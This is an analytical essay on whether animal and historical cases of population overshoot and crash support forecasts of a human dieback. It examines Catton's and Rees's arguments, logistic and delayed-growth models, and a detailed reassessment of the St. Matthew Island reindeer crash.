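# Population overshoot and collapse: the animal and historical cases, and whether they apply to humanity

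## What overshoot is, and the argument from past crashes to humanity

A population is in overshoot when it has grown larger than its environment can support indefinitely and survives by using up a stored supply. The idea comes from ecology and the management of grazing land, where it describes herds that eat a pasture faster than it regrows. Such herds sometimes die off within a season or two, and since the mid-twentieth century a number of writers have asked whether humanity is heading the same way. In *Overshoot* (1980), the American sociologist William Catton argued that it is. The Canadian ecologist William Rees made the same argument more bluntly in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* (2023), calling a major "population correction" inevitable.

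Whether they are right depends mostly on evidence, but partly on what the words mean. "Overshoot", "crash" and "collapse" do not imply one another, though people who write about this subject often use them as if they did.

### Living on income and living on savings

Carrying capacity, which ecologists write as K, is the largest population that can live in an environment indefinitely without degrading it. A stock is a stored supply that use can exhaust, such as an oilfield or a mat of slow-growing lichen. A flow is a supply that renews itself each year, such as rainfall or the new season's grass. Drawdown is the use of a stock faster than nature replaces it. It can feed a population for a time, but it does not raise K because it cannot continue indefinitely.

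A population in overshoot is like a household living off its savings. Suppose the household earns 28,000 a year in wages and has 100,000 in the bank at 2 per cent interest, which brings in another 2,000. It can spend 30,000 a year indefinitely. If it spends 40,000 instead, it can still pay every bill for nine years and will look prosperous, but its savings run out in the tenth. It must then live on 28,000 a year, less than it could have spent all along, because it no longer earns interest. Natural stocks such as fish, forests and soil are like the savings in that they produce what a population can use each year. A population that depletes them therefore lowers its own carrying capacity (K).

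If a population depends on a single food, and the land yields Y tonnes of it a year while each individual eats c tonnes a year, then the carrying capacity K is Y/c. A population N larger than K must take cN − Y tonnes from the store every year, so a store of S tonnes lasts about S/(cN − Y) years, or less if N is still growing. When a population needs several resources, the one in shortest supply relative to need sets K, a rule that Catton took from the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig.

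A reindeer cannot survive on much less food than it eats, but people differ enormously in how much they consume, especially energy. A human population can therefore get out of overshoot by lowering c as well as N.

### Overshoot, crash and collapse come apart

A dieback is a large fall in population caused by deaths, whether fast or slow. A crash is a dieback that happens within one year or a few. Societal collapse is a rapid loss of political and economic organisation, with or without a fall in population.

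A population can exceed carrying capacity without crashing. It spends some time above capacity before any effects appear, and it may return within capacity through fewer births, emigration or, if it is human, lower consumption. A country can also live far beyond the capacity of its own land. In *Dependence on Phantom Carrying Capacity*, a chapter of Catton's book that the website Resilience reposted in 2005, he cited the food scientist Georg Borgstrom's figures that by 1965 Britain drew 48 per cent of its sustenance from other nations and 6.5 per cent from the sea. Britain's population did not crash afterwards. Whether this counts as overshoot depends on the suppliers, since imported wheat is a renewable supply for as long as the exporter's soil holds up.

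A crash can also happen without overshoot. In 1739 an early deep freeze in Ireland destroyed the potatoes in the ground and most of those in storage. About 300,000 people died, according to *Summary of Overshoot*, an unsigned digest of Catton's book with page references. Dependence on one crop made the frost deadlier, but the frost caused the crash without any earlier depletion of resources.

Rees reports a consensus that societal collapse always involves a loss of political and economic complexity, but he treats a large fall in population only as possible. The Great Depression, which Catton discussed in *Industrialization: Prelude to Collapse*, another chapter of the book, was a partial collapse that brought great hardship but no dieback. Banks failed and trade broke down although the world had not run short of essential fuels or materials. Americans who could no longer buy what they needed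 went back to places where they could grow it, and the country's farm population, which had been shrinking, rose by more than a million between 1929 and 1933.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a human dieback is an argument from analogy. It needs four premises:

1. Animal populations that overshoot crash.
2. Human societies have done the same.
3. Humanity now exceeds Earth's carrying capacity.
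4. Nothing that distinguishes modern humanity prevents the same outcome.

If all four hold, a large dieback is the thing to expect.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Someone might accept that animal herds crash but deny that any human society has suffered mass deaths from overusing its resources. Someone else might accept that humanity uses more each year than the Earth regenerates but expect smaller families or new energy sources to close the gap without mass death.

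Premise 4 matters most because animal cases cannot establish it. Even many cases of starving herds tell us little about a species with contraception and power stations unless those differences are irrelevant, and that needs a separate argument. Premise 2 therefore matters a great deal to people who accept the analogy. If societies that could plan and trade still overshot and died back, planning and trade protect less well than they seem to.

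Neither Catton nor Rees sets out the argument in this form, but Rees opens with four premises, two of which overlap with those given here: that humanity is already in advanced overshoot, and that *Homo sapiens* remains subject to the same natural laws as every other organism.

### Catton's version

Catton devoted most of his effort to premise 3. He argued that people have enlarged the planet's capacity to support them in two ways. They first used the "takeover method", displacing other species, and often other peoples, from the land, which diverted an existing flow of resources to human use. From about 1800 they added the "drawdown method", running their farms and factories on coal and then on oil, which uses up a stock. Catton called the extra support from drawdown "phantom carrying capacity", and measured it by the part of a population that cannot be permanently supported once the temporary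 resource is gone.

Catton then estimated how fast people were using up fossil fuel. Photosynthesis put the oxygen into the atmosphere, and for every molecule of oxygen it released, an atom of carbon ended up in the ground. He divided that buried carbon by the roughly 600 million years it took to accumulate and got about 625,000 tons a year. He assumed that carbon is now being buried at no more than half that rate. In the 1970s people were burning more than four billion tons a year, so they were using fossil fuel more than 10,000 times faster than nature was replacing it.

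A second calculation converted this into a number of people. The average American in 1970 used energy equal to about 58 barrels of oil. An acre of corn, distilled into alcohol, would yield a net equivalent of almost three barrels, so each American would need about 20 acres of good farmland. The country had slightly more than five acres per person. At that rate its farms could support 51 million people at most, even if all the corn were used for fuel.

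The carbon ratio shows that heavy use of fossil fuel must end sometime. The corn figure is much weaker evidence. It covers only one inefficient crop fuel, at 1970 levels of consumption, and leaves out every other way of getting energy from sunlight, wind, water or uranium. It is a lower bound on K under odd assumptions, but Catton treated it as close to K itself.

Catton used the example of a pond to argue that drawdown leads to a crash. Nutrients from dead leaves wash into a pond over the winter. When the water warms, algae multiply, use up the nutrients within weeks and die off in huge numbers. Coal and oil are also the remains of dead organisms, so he classed industrial people among the species that bloom on such remains and expected a crash "of some sort" to follow.

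Larger animals appear mainly in the book's later chapters. Catton cites the reindeer of St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, whose numbers fell from about 6,000 in 1963 to 42 by 1966. He also cites lemmings, which strip the Alaskan vegetation every three or four years and then almost vanish, and the sika deer of James Island, which crashed although they had plenty to eat, apparently because crowding put them under stress. He treats Easter Island as proof that the same thing has happened to people. He concludes from these cases that "species differences are no protection" and that only the manner of dying varies.

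He counted that variety as support, but it also weakens his argument. A herd that dies while it still has food is no evidence for a forecast that depends on fossil fuel running out. His examples are also all populations that crashed, so they cannot show how often overshoot ends in a crash.

The weakest step concerns consumption. Catton saw that lowering c was a way out of overshoot. He called human beings together with their fuel-hungry machines *Homo colossus*, and allowed that the die-off might fall more on *colossus* than on *sapiens*, with people giving up the machines and surviving. He doubted that they would do it in time. His main evidence was the work of the sociologist W. I. Thomas, who studied Polish immigrants to America between 1908 and 1918 and concluded that people keep to accustomed ways for as long as circumstances allow. Catton also cited the violence that had broken out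 among American motorists queuing for petrol. This is weak support, since people may fight hard to keep their cars and still give them up long before they starve. Catton's better argument was that modern harvests depend on fuel and fertiliser, so cutting energy use could mean cutting food.

He was also less fatalistic than a summary of the book suggests. He closed by advising people to act as though overshoot had already happened, because he thought planning to soften a crash was the most likely way to avert one.

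### Rees's version

Rees, of the University of British Columbia, argues more from general biology than from particular herds. He thinks people, like all other species, can multiply exponentially, tend to consume whatever resources they can reach, and spread into all the suitable habitat open to them. For most of the 250,000 years of human existence, disease, hunger and hostile neighbours kept these tendencies in check, and local populations hovered near local carrying capacity. Then public health and fossil fuels weakened these checks. The human population grew from one billion in the early 1800s to eight billion in 2022, while the world's real economic output grew more than a hundredfold.

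Rees argues that this boom has run on stocks of soil, forest, fish, minerals and, above all, fuel. Fossil fuels still supplied 82 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2021. He doubts that wind and solar power can replace them as fast as the climate requires, and he cites analysts who think the world should prepare for as much as 50 per cent less energy. He expects less energy to mean less output and less food, so that the old checks return and the population falls. He calls the cycle "one-off" because the stocks will not refill, which rules out a second boom. He thinks extinction is unlikely, and the estimates he cites for the Earth's long-term capacity run from 100 million to three billion people.

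For premises 1 and 2 he mostly relies on other people's work. In a comment quoted in Stable Planet Alliance's *Why a major population correction is inevitable*, he combines the two premises, describing a cycle of growth and decay that scholars have studied in dozens of human societies and that is common elsewhere in nature. The paper itself claims only that *some* animal species repeatedly boom and bust.

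His defence of premise 4 is an attack on "human exceptionalism", the belief that culture and ingenuity free people from natural limits. Part of this is plainly right. Human demand must in the end fit within what the Earth provides. But it does not follow that deaths will do the fitting, and smaller families or lower consumption could do it instead. Rees's own figures show how much room there is in c, since he attributes three quarters of excess material consumption to date to the high-income countries. (He also notes that in recent decades population growth has driven about 80 per cent of the increase in humanity's ecological footprint, the productive area that its demand requires.)

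His argument about foresight is stronger. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 modelling study, warned of collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century. When he wrote, it had been in print for half a century and governments had held 27 United Nations climate conferences, but fossil fuel use had not fallen. Foresight may do little to protect a species that does not slow down in response.

Still, Rees's claims grow stronger faster than his evidence does. Near the start, he writes that present trends "may well precipitate" economic contraction and a population correction. Later he says the correction seems inevitable if modern society keeps to its present course, and by the last page he says widespread collapse arguably "cannot be averted". His evidence supports the conditional forecast much better than the unconditional one, which also depends on his judgement that societies will not change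 course. He bases that judgement on his reading of their record so far.

### Four tests for a case

A sudden fall in numbers, or a ruined city, is not yet an example of overshoot and dieback. A case supports premise 1 or premise 2 only if it passes four tests:

1. Was the population large relative to the yearly yield?
2. Did it measurably draw down the stock?
3. Did numbers fall through deaths, and not only through migration?
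4. Did the drawdown cause the fall, and not an outside shock?

The Irish famine of the 1840s, which Catton used as a warning, shows how the tests work. Ireland had about eight million people in 1841, and a large share of them lived on potatoes with little to spare, so the case arguably passes the test of size against yield. Deaths were certainly part of the fall in population. Roughly a million people died, though at least as many emigrated, and a census alone would not separate the two. The evidence for drawdown is weaker. *Summary of Overshoot* says intensive farming was degrading the soil, but it offers this as a probable consequence of the farming and gives no measurements of the soil. The immediate cause of the famine was a plant disease that arrived from overseas. The same digest calls it highly probable that a crash would have come eventually even without the blight. That may be true,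 but a famine set off by the blight cannot be evidence of what would have happened without it. The famine does show the danger of living on a single crop.

Shocks and drawdown often occur together, so the causal test is whether the same winter, drought or disease would have killed as many if the stock had been intact. The best evidence is a neighbouring population that had the same weather but an undepleted food supply. Ecologists can sometimes find one on a nearby island. Historians seldom can, so they have to rely on the order of events and ask whether the soil or forest was lost before the population fell.

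## How a population can outgrow its food supply and then crash

In the simplest equations for population growth, crowding slows growth as numbers rise, and the population levels off at carrying capacity without overshooting it. A herd can exceed that limit and then die back if it responds to crowding too late, lives for a while on a store of food that is not replenished, or damages the land that feeds it. Ecologists have written equations for each of these mechanisms and compared some of them with counts of real herds.

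### Growth that stops at the limit

The basic equation is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1836:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the yearly growth rate of a population with no crowding. The bracket is the share of capacity still free. A tiny population grows at almost the full rate r, a population at half of K grows at half that rate, and growth stops at K. Ecologists call any effect of a population's own size on its births or deaths density dependence. In the logistic equation this effect is instant, so a population that starts below K approaches it and never crosses it, as *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) shows.

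Many large animals breed once a year, so ecologists often use a yearly version, in which exp means "e to the power of":

N next year = N × exp[r(1 − N/K)]

A herd that adds a whole year's young before crowding acts again can overshoot, but only if it breeds impossibly fast. In *Testing the Irruptive Paradigm of Large-Herbivore Dynamics*, Forsyth and Caley (2006) put the threshold for a boom and crash at a growth rate, r, above 2, which means multiplying more than sevenfold in a year. A reindeer cow bears one calf a year, so a herd can at most double. The highest r they estimated for any herd was 0.422, or about 52 per cent a year. At that rate, with a carrying capacity, K, of 45, a herd of 15 would reach 44 in nine years and stay there.

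### Crowding that takes effect late

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson changed one term of the logistic. His example was the water flea. The number of eggs a female carries depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, and by the time they hatch, other females' young may have filled the remaining space. He therefore made growth depend on the population T years earlier, N(t − T):

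dN/dt = rN[1 − N(t − T)/K]

In the delayed logistic model, a herd grows or shrinks depending on whether its size T years ago was below or above the carrying capacity, K. When the herd passes K, its size T years ago was still below K, so it keeps growing for another T years. Once it starts to fall, it keeps falling until T years after it has dropped below K again.

The size of the swings depends on r multiplied by T, which measures how much growth fits into the delay. If the product is below about 0.37 (1/e), the population rises smoothly to K. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it swings above and below K by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. Above 1.57, the swings never die out. In Ruan's example, where r is 0.15, a population with a delay of 8 settles and one with a delay of 11 cycles forever. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) later showed that every population with a product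 below 1.57 ends up at K, whatever its starting point, which was still unproven when Ruan wrote.

Forsyth and Caley fitted the yearly version of this equation to ibex, a kind of wild goat, in the Swiss National Park. They got an r of 0.138, a delay of eight years and a K of 200. Multiplying r by the delay gives 1.10, so the swings should shrink. Starting from the seven ibex released in 1920, the fitted equation gives a peak of about 290 in 1956 and a low of about 150 in 1973. The real herd peaked at 280 in 1963 and fell to 128 in 1970, according to Forsyth (2006), in *Controls on the Population Dynamics of Invading Mammals*.

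For the reindeer of St. Paul, an Alaskan island in the Bering Sea, the estimates are a growth rate (r) of 0.194, a delay of 12 years and a carrying capacity (K) of 343. Multiplying r by the delay gives 2.33, well into the range that produces lasting cycles. Starting from 25 animals in 1911, the equation climbs to about 1,500 in 1937 and drops to 16 by 1950. The real herd numbered just over 2,000 in 1938 and eight in 1950. If the calculation continues, the herd shrinks to slightly less than one animal, then recovers and begins another cycle. A real herd could not recover from that, so on an island a cycle this violent would end in extinction.

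The good fit does not mean that reindeer respond to crowding 12 years late. Hutchinson's equation has no separate terms for births and deaths, which *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) reports as the main objection to it. In the 1950s A. J. Nicholson kept a population of Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation can reproduce that cycle only with a delay of about nine days, but the real delay is about 15. A later model, which delayed births but not deaths, gave the right delay. Forsyth suggests that in grazing animals the fitted delay may happen to match the time that plants take to grow back. If so, the 12 years on St. Paul probably reflect the island's slow-growing lichens more than the reindeer themselves.

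### A store that the herd can eat only once

Animals that people release on an island without grazers find plants that have been accumulating for a long time. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold described in 1943 how deer could live on such a store and then run out. Forsyth and Caley put the idea into the yearly logistic by adding a surplus, S, which shrinks by the same amount every year until it is gone in year t_K:

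N next year = N × exp{r[1 − N/(K + S(1 − t/t_K))]}

S is measured in animals, so a surplus of 500 means extra food for 500 animals. After year t_K the surplus term drops out, leaving the plain logistic equation with its limit at K.

They call this the Leopold model, and it best matched the counts from St. George, a smaller island near St. Paul where officials released 15 reindeer in 1911. The fitted values were an r of 0.422, a K of 45 and a surplus of 500 that ran out in 15 years. At the start there is food for 545 animals. The 15 reindeer take up less than 3 per cent of that capacity, so they grow at almost the full rate and number 23 a year later. Repeating the calculation gives:

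| Year | Animals the food can support | Herd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 545 | 15 |
| 3 | 445 | 50 |
| 6 | 345 | 140 |
| 9 | 245 | 237 |
| 10 | 212 | 240 |
| 12 | 145 | 202 |
| 14 | 78 | 137 |
| 15 | 45 | 100 |
| 16 | 45 | 60 |
| 19 | 45 | 47 |

The herd overshoots in year 3, when it passes 45 animals, but it still has plenty to eat and is growing by 45 per cent a year. It peaks in year 10, at more than five times K, because the shrinking food supply can no longer support growth. The steepest loss comes after the surplus runs out, when 100 animals are living on land that can feed 45, and the herd shrinks by 40 per cent within a year.

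The real herd followed a similar pattern. *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change* (Klein and Shulski, 2011) reports that it peaked at 222 animals after 11 years and stayed between 40 and 60 for the next 15. But Forsyth and Caley estimated the model's values from the same series of counts, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Hunting, which the model leaves out, may also explain part of the fall. Forsyth's chapter records that hunters killed between 10 and 22 per cent of the herd each year from 1918 to 1926, the years around the peak.

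The figure of 45 for K is also doubtful. Klein and Shulski write that the herd survived at a low level until people brought in more animals in 1980, but *Land Mammals*, a page by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, says it had died out by 1953. If NOAA is right, the island could not support even 45 reindeer indefinitely. Forsyth and Caley note that K may in effect be zero, because the reindeer on both islands apparently ate almost nothing but lichens, which grow back very slowly. A botanist who examined lichens on the islands in 1892 thought they needed at least 20 years to develop fully, even in that unusually favourable climate.

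In the model, the surplus also shrinks as time passes, whether or not animals eat it. A herd that grew at only 0.057 a year, as red deer on the Scottish island of Rum did, would number 32 after 15 years and would never have needed the surplus, but the surplus would still be gone. Forsyth and Caley call this part of their model simplistic but defend it as good enough for comparing hypotheses.

### Damage that lowers the limit

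In the Leopold model, the land can feed 45 reindeer both before and after the boom, but a real herd can lower this carrying capacity by eating the plants that next year's growth comes from.

In 1976 the ecologist Graeme Caughley modelled a herd and its food plants with two linked equations. The plants grow logistically, minus what the animals eat, and the herd grows when plants are abundant and shrinks when they are scarce. Logistic regrowth is fastest when the vegetation is at half its maximum. At a tenth of the maximum it is only 36 per cent as fast, so a herd that grazes the plants down that far has cut its own yearly food supply by almost two thirds. Caughley ran the equations for an imaginary release of white-tailed deer and got a boom, a fall and a series of shrinking swings. He chose plausible values for the deer and the plants rather than measuring them. The economists James Brander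 and Scott Taylor later built a model of Easter Island with the same structure.

There is good evidence that overgrazing can do lasting damage. Klein's *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* compares that island, whose reindeer Catton cited, with neighbouring Hall Island, which had no history of grazing. Twenty-two years after the St. Matthew herd crashed, the lichens there had recovered to only 10 per cent of their natural mass, and mosses had spread over much of the bare ground. Whether such damage lowers K for reindeer depends on what else they can eat. Gunn, Miller and Barry (2003) argue in *Conservation of erupting ungulate populations on islands* that lichens are not essential winter food. They cite a herd on the Arctic islands of Svalbard that lost its favourite lichens, ate more moss and went on breeding well.

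### How often herds follow the pattern

When a population rises to a peak and then crashes to a lower level, ecologists call it an irruption, or sometimes an eruption. The standard description, the Riney-Caughley model, has four stages: an initial increase, a levelling-off at the peak, a decline, and a long period of small fluctuations around a lower number. Caughley defined the stages by growth rate alone, which is positive, then zero, then negative, then zero again.

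Caughley (1970), in *Eruption of Ungulate Populations, with Emphasis on Himalayan Thar in New Zealand*, tested the idea on thar, goat-like animals that settlers had released in the Southern Alps in 1904. He could not watch a herd for 50 years, so he sampled thar at different distances from the release point and used distance as a substitute for time. The thar were increasing at a rate of 0.13 a year where they had arrived recently, and at 0.01 in an area they had occupied for longer. Most of the difference came from deaths in the first year of life, and births changed much less. But Caughley had no growth rate for the decline stage, and Forsyth points out that without one the results fit an ordinary logistic curve equally well.

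Caughley's thar did not crash either. He defined an eruption as an increase over at least two generations followed by a "marked decline", and the decline he drew took nearly a decade. Gunn and colleagues think later ecologists added the crash to the model because they remembered two striking graphs, one of deer on the Kaibab plateau in Arizona and one of the St. Matthew reindeer.

Forsyth and Caley ran a more demanding test, comparing four models: the logistic, the delayed logistic, the Leopold model, and a "Caughley model" that combined a surplus with a delay. They looked for herds with at least 20 yearly counts from the time of introduction, no hunting or mammalian predators, and complete censuses. Only the ibex met all three conditions, so they relaxed the conditions to get seven herds. They scored each model on how well it fitted, with a penalty for each additional parameter.

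| Herd | Best model | Fitted delay, or years until the surplus was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic sheep, New South Wales | Caughley | Delay 3 years; surplus gone in 39 |
| Ibex, Swiss National Park | Delayed logistic | Delay 8 years |
| Reindeer, St. George | Leopold | Surplus gone in 15 years |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | Delayed logistic | Delay 12 years |
| Reindeer, Svalbard | Leopold | Surplus gone in 16 years |
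| Bighorn sheep, Alberta | Leopold and delayed logistic, almost level | Surplus gone in 2 years, or delay 9 years |
| Red deer, Rum | Delayed logistic and plain logistic, almost level | Delay 5 years |

For the Alberta sheep, the Leopold model scored slightly better than the delayed logistic, but Forsyth and Caley preferred the delayed logistic because the Leopold model implied a surplus large enough for 43,281 sheep, which they thought unreasonable. They concluded that six of the seven herds irrupted and that the Rum deer did not. On Rum even the delayed model gives no overshoot, since 0.057 times 5 is only 0.29.

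The figure of six herds out of seven overstates the support for the full pattern. Forsyth and Caley counted the delayed logistic as an irruptive model, although they had noted that it does not capture a crash followed by recovery to a lower level. They included three of the six herds on the basis of this model, and one of these, the Alberta sheep, had no dramatic crash. They acknowledge that no study had measured the food, which their explanation depends on. They also warn that ecologists may be more likely to publish counts of herds that crash than of herds that do not.

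A later study largely avoids that last problem. Duncan, Dexter and colleagues (2020), in *Eruptive dynamics are common in managed mammal populations*, examined 169 Australian populations of 20 mammal species, which managers had monitored after reducing the number of foxes that preyed on them. Only 44 populations, about a quarter, rose to a peak and then declined during monitoring. Some of the others may not have had time, since slow-growing species took longer to peak and monitoring lasted between 8 and 29 years. The study does not directly test whether animal populations in overshoot crash, because many of the other 125 may never have exceeded carrying capacity.

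A population curve alone cannot show what caused a decline. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017) makes this point about invading species, whose numbers may boom and bust for many different reasons. In Yellowstone, pronghorn rose to about 600 by 1991, crashed to 235 by 1995 and then stayed at or below that level. *Irruptive population dynamics in Yellowstone pronghorn* suggests that elk and mule deer had helped to strip the sagebrush the pronghorn needed, although the counts alone look like those of a herd that ate out its own food.

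### Why some herds crash and others level off

The deer on the Scottish island of Rum stopped increasing because their births fell early as they became crowded. The share of three-year-old females giving birth dropped from 60 to 10 per cent, and the share of mothers conceiving again the year after rearing a calf from 90 to 30 per cent. Numbers then stayed between 290 and 350 throughout the 1980s. Clutton-Brock, Illius and colleagues compared these deer with the Soay sheep of Hirta, another Scottish island, in *Stability and Instability in Ungulate Populations* (1997). Most of the sheep conceive in their first year and every year after that, and crowding hardly affects them until there are far more sheep than the winter pasture can feed. Then sheep of all ages die together, and the population swings between about 700 and 1,500 every three or four years.

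The size of the boom also depends on how much uneaten food has built up. Caughley argued that animals already living in a place have usually eaten the accumulated plants, so removing hunters or predators leads to a smaller boom than releasing animals on fresh land. In Forsyth and Caley's test, the two herds that grew after people stopped hunting or culling them, the Rum deer and the Alberta sheep, had the mildest population swings, though two herds are a small sample. The speed at which predators are removed may also matter. In *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom‐bust dynamics following predator removal*, a simulation study, removing predators quickly made the herbivores more likely to strip the vegetation and crash, and removing them more gradually could prevent this.

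Some animals have little effect on their future food supply. Deer in some New Zealand forests eat large amounts of fallen leaves from trees too tall for them to browse, so they do little to reduce next year's supply, though they can still eat the seedlings that would replace the trees. In dry parts of New South Wales, the amount of pasture depends largely on rain, and a large field experiment found that neither pasture nor the growth rate of feral pigs fell as the pigs became more crowded.

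Weather can also kill on its own. Gunn and colleagues count at least nine crashes among introduced reindeer on seven Alaskan islands, at least five of them in severe winters. They also describe crashes among wild caribou in Arctic Canada in years of exceptional snow and ice, some when the animals were already very sparse. But crowding can make a hard winter deadlier. Caughley found that thar had the least fat in the areas where he thought they were in decline, and an animal with little fat has less to live on when snow covers its food.

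## Crashes in reindeer, deer, sheep and bacteria

The reindeer of St. Matthew Island are the animal case closest to Catton's account of humanity. A few animals found a large, untouched store of food, multiplied until they had eaten most of it, and then nearly all died. Ecologists agree on this sequence but disagree about whether the herd starved because it had eaten its food or because snow buried what remained.

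### Twenty-nine reindeer on St. Matthew Island

St. Matthew is an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard, which ran a radio navigation station there, landed 24 female and five male reindeer as emergency food for its men. The men soon left without shooting any. The island's only native land mammals were voles and arctic foxes, so grown reindeer had no predators or competitors there. Thick mats of lichen, which reindeer depend on in winter, covered much of the low ground.

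The biologist David Klein and his assistant James Whisenhant spent part of the summer of 1957 on Saint Matthew Island. In *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*, Klein and Whisenhant (1958) reported counting 1,226 reindeer in a four-day search on foot, a figure they raised to 1,350 to allow for animals hidden by fog. The herd had grown by an average of 34 per cent a year and was in excellent condition. Two large bulls that they shot had three to four inches of rump fat. Yet the reindeer had already eliminated almost all the lichen on much of their winter range.

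Klein returned in the summer of 1963 and counted the herd from two Coast Guard helicopters. There were 6,000 reindeer, or 18 per square kilometre.

Nobody saw the reindeer die, but Klein pieced together what had happened in his 1968 paper on the crash, which Lee (2023) reposted in *Note to File*. The crew of a Navy plane that flew over the island in May 1964 saw no reindeer, which Klein's team put down to the plane's speed. In August 1965, Coast Guard men who had landed to hunt found about 40 reindeer and many skeletons, already bleached white. When Klein returned in 1966, he counted 42 reindeer, with no calves or yearlings. He shot ten for study, including the only male he found on the island. It was light, its antlers were smaller than the females', and Klein thought it had probably been unable to breed. None of the females he examined seemed to have conceived since the die-off. The last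 reindeer probably died in 1982, according to Klein.

### The evidence that the herd ate out its food

Klein thought four causes had acted together. The reindeer had overgrazed the lichens, too many of them were competing for what was left, they went into the winter in poor condition, and the snow was extraordinarily deep.

The reindeer clearly overgrazed St. Matthew. Lichens covered 74 per cent of Klein's study plots in 1957 and 13 per cent in 1963. The lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep on ungrazed Hall Island, but seldom deeper than one centimetre on St. Matthew's old winter range. Most of what remained there was broken and loose, because trampling had shattered the lichens and the wind had carried pieces away. Lichens grow back so slowly that for a herd they are almost a fixed supply. *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski,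 2009) reports that in 2005, 41 years after the crash, St. Matthew had only 12 per cent as much lichen as Hall, and attributes part of the delay to a warmer and drier climate.

The herd was also far too large by the standards of the time. Klein cited a recommended maximum of 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, or between 2,000 and 2,300 animals on this island, which the herd would have passed in about 1959. But perhaps half the island is bare rock, and if the recommendation applies only to ground with plants on it, the herd was already too large in 1957. Recommended densities come from other ranges and are rough guides at best, but on either reading the reindeer kept multiplying for about four years or more after passing the limit.

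Between 1957 and 1963 the average weight of the reindeer also fell, by 38 per cent among adult females and 43 per cent among adult males. But the animals of 1957 had been unusually heavy, and those of 1963 still weighed about as much as domestic reindeer elsewhere. One of the females that Klein shot in the summer of 1963 had abundant fat. The drop in weight is good evidence that crowding had cut each animal's share of the best food, but it does little to show that the herd was already close to starving.

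The reindeer starved. Marrow fat can last five years or more in a dead animal's bones, but every marrow cavity Klein opened was empty. He recorded the age and sex of 241 skeletons, and worked out from the size of four unborn calves that their mothers had died in late February and March. Often ten or more skeletons lay close together, as if a band had bedded down and died there. The skeletons can't show whether the reindeer had eaten all their food or could not dig down to it, because starvation leaves the same signs in either case.

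### Whether the snow would have killed them anyway

In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), Canadian Wildlife Service biologists Miller, Barry and Calvert argued that the snow would have killed the herd whatever the state of its food. They went back to Klein's original counts and found a mistake. Klein had reported 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 and only 60 in 1963, which looks like a herd already failing to raise its young. But the 75 came from a sample of 219 animals, mostly small bands of cows with calves. Klein and Whisenhant had called that sample "probably biased", and their estimate for the whole herd in 1957 was 60 calves per 100 cows, the same as in 1963.

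The correction is convincing. When food runs short, young animals usually suffer first, as in Caughley's thar, so if calves were as common in 1963 as in 1957, one of the clearest signs of a food shortage was missing.

Their argument from the herd's growth is weaker, because the numbers are too rough to show whether growth was slowing. The herd grew from 1,350 to 6,000 in six years, an average of 28 per cent a year, which is close to the fastest rate that ecologists expect of caribou. Miller and colleagues infer that hunger had not begun to slow the herd's growth. But growth could have slowed in the last year or two and still averaged 28 per cent, and the figures are not quite consistent. Miller and colleagues put calves at 21 per cent of the herd in the summer of 1957 and 20 per cent in 1963. The other four fifths must have been alive the summer before, so even if no reindeer had died, the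 herd could have grown by only 25 to 27 per cent in either year. Perhaps calves were more common in the years between, or perhaps one of the counts was wrong. The figures for yearlings also disagree. Klein's sample of living animals in 1963 had 26 yearlings to every 100 cows, and his skeletons had 65. Miller and colleagues distrust both figures and suppose that the truth lay in between.

The winter was extreme. Snow was the deepest on record on St. Paul and Nunivak, the nearest islands with weather stations. *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, an article from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, describes almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964, with wind chills below minus 40 degrees for a week.

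Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from the islands of the Canadian High Arctic. Peary caribou on Bathurst Island crashed in four separate years between 1973 and 1997, each time because of exceptional snow and ice, even though their population was at most a hundredth as dense as that of the St. Matthew reindeer. Muskoxen, which eat different plants, crashed in the same years.

| Herd | Winter | Animals per square kilometre beforehand | Loss within the year |
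|---|---|---|---|
| Caribou, Bathurst Island | 1973–74 | 0.04 | 68% |
| Caribou, Bathurst Island | 1994–95 | 0.18 | 30% |
| Caribou, Bathurst Island | 1995–96 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Caribou, Bathurst Island | 1996–97 | 0.03 | 83% |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | 1938–39 | 19.1 | Under 7% |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | 1939–40 | 17.8 | 36% |
| Reindeer, St. Matthew | 1963–64 | 18 | 99% |

These figures rule out any simple link between crowding and crashing. The sparsest caribou declined by 83 per cent in a year. The St. Paul reindeer, as crowded as those on St. Matthew, declined by less than 7 per cent in one year and 36 per cent in the next. Miller and colleagues are right that a herd can crash without being crowded, and that hunger alone would not normally kill 99 per cent of a herd in the first year of its decline.

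They go further and claim, on much weaker evidence, that the St. Matthew herd would have crashed just as badly with fewer reindeer and plenty of lichen. No caribou population in the table fell by more than 83 per cent in a single year, although the Canadian islands are far colder (about 25 degrees Celsius colder than St. Paul in February 1964).

Two neighbouring herds went through the same winter. Klein pointed out that the reindeer on St. Paul survived it well, and that those on Nunivak suffered considerable losses but no large die-off. Both are useful comparisons because he considered the winters on St. Matthew to be generally milder than those on Nunivak and harsher than those on St. Paul. Miller and colleagues report that 2.6 metres of snow fell on St. Paul that winter (the Geophysical Institute gives 140 inches, or 3.6 metres), and they argue that the same amount, if it stayed on the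 ground, would have been enough to starve 99 per cent of the St. Matthew herd. But most of the St. Paul reindeer survived that snowfall, which Miller and colleagues do not discuss.

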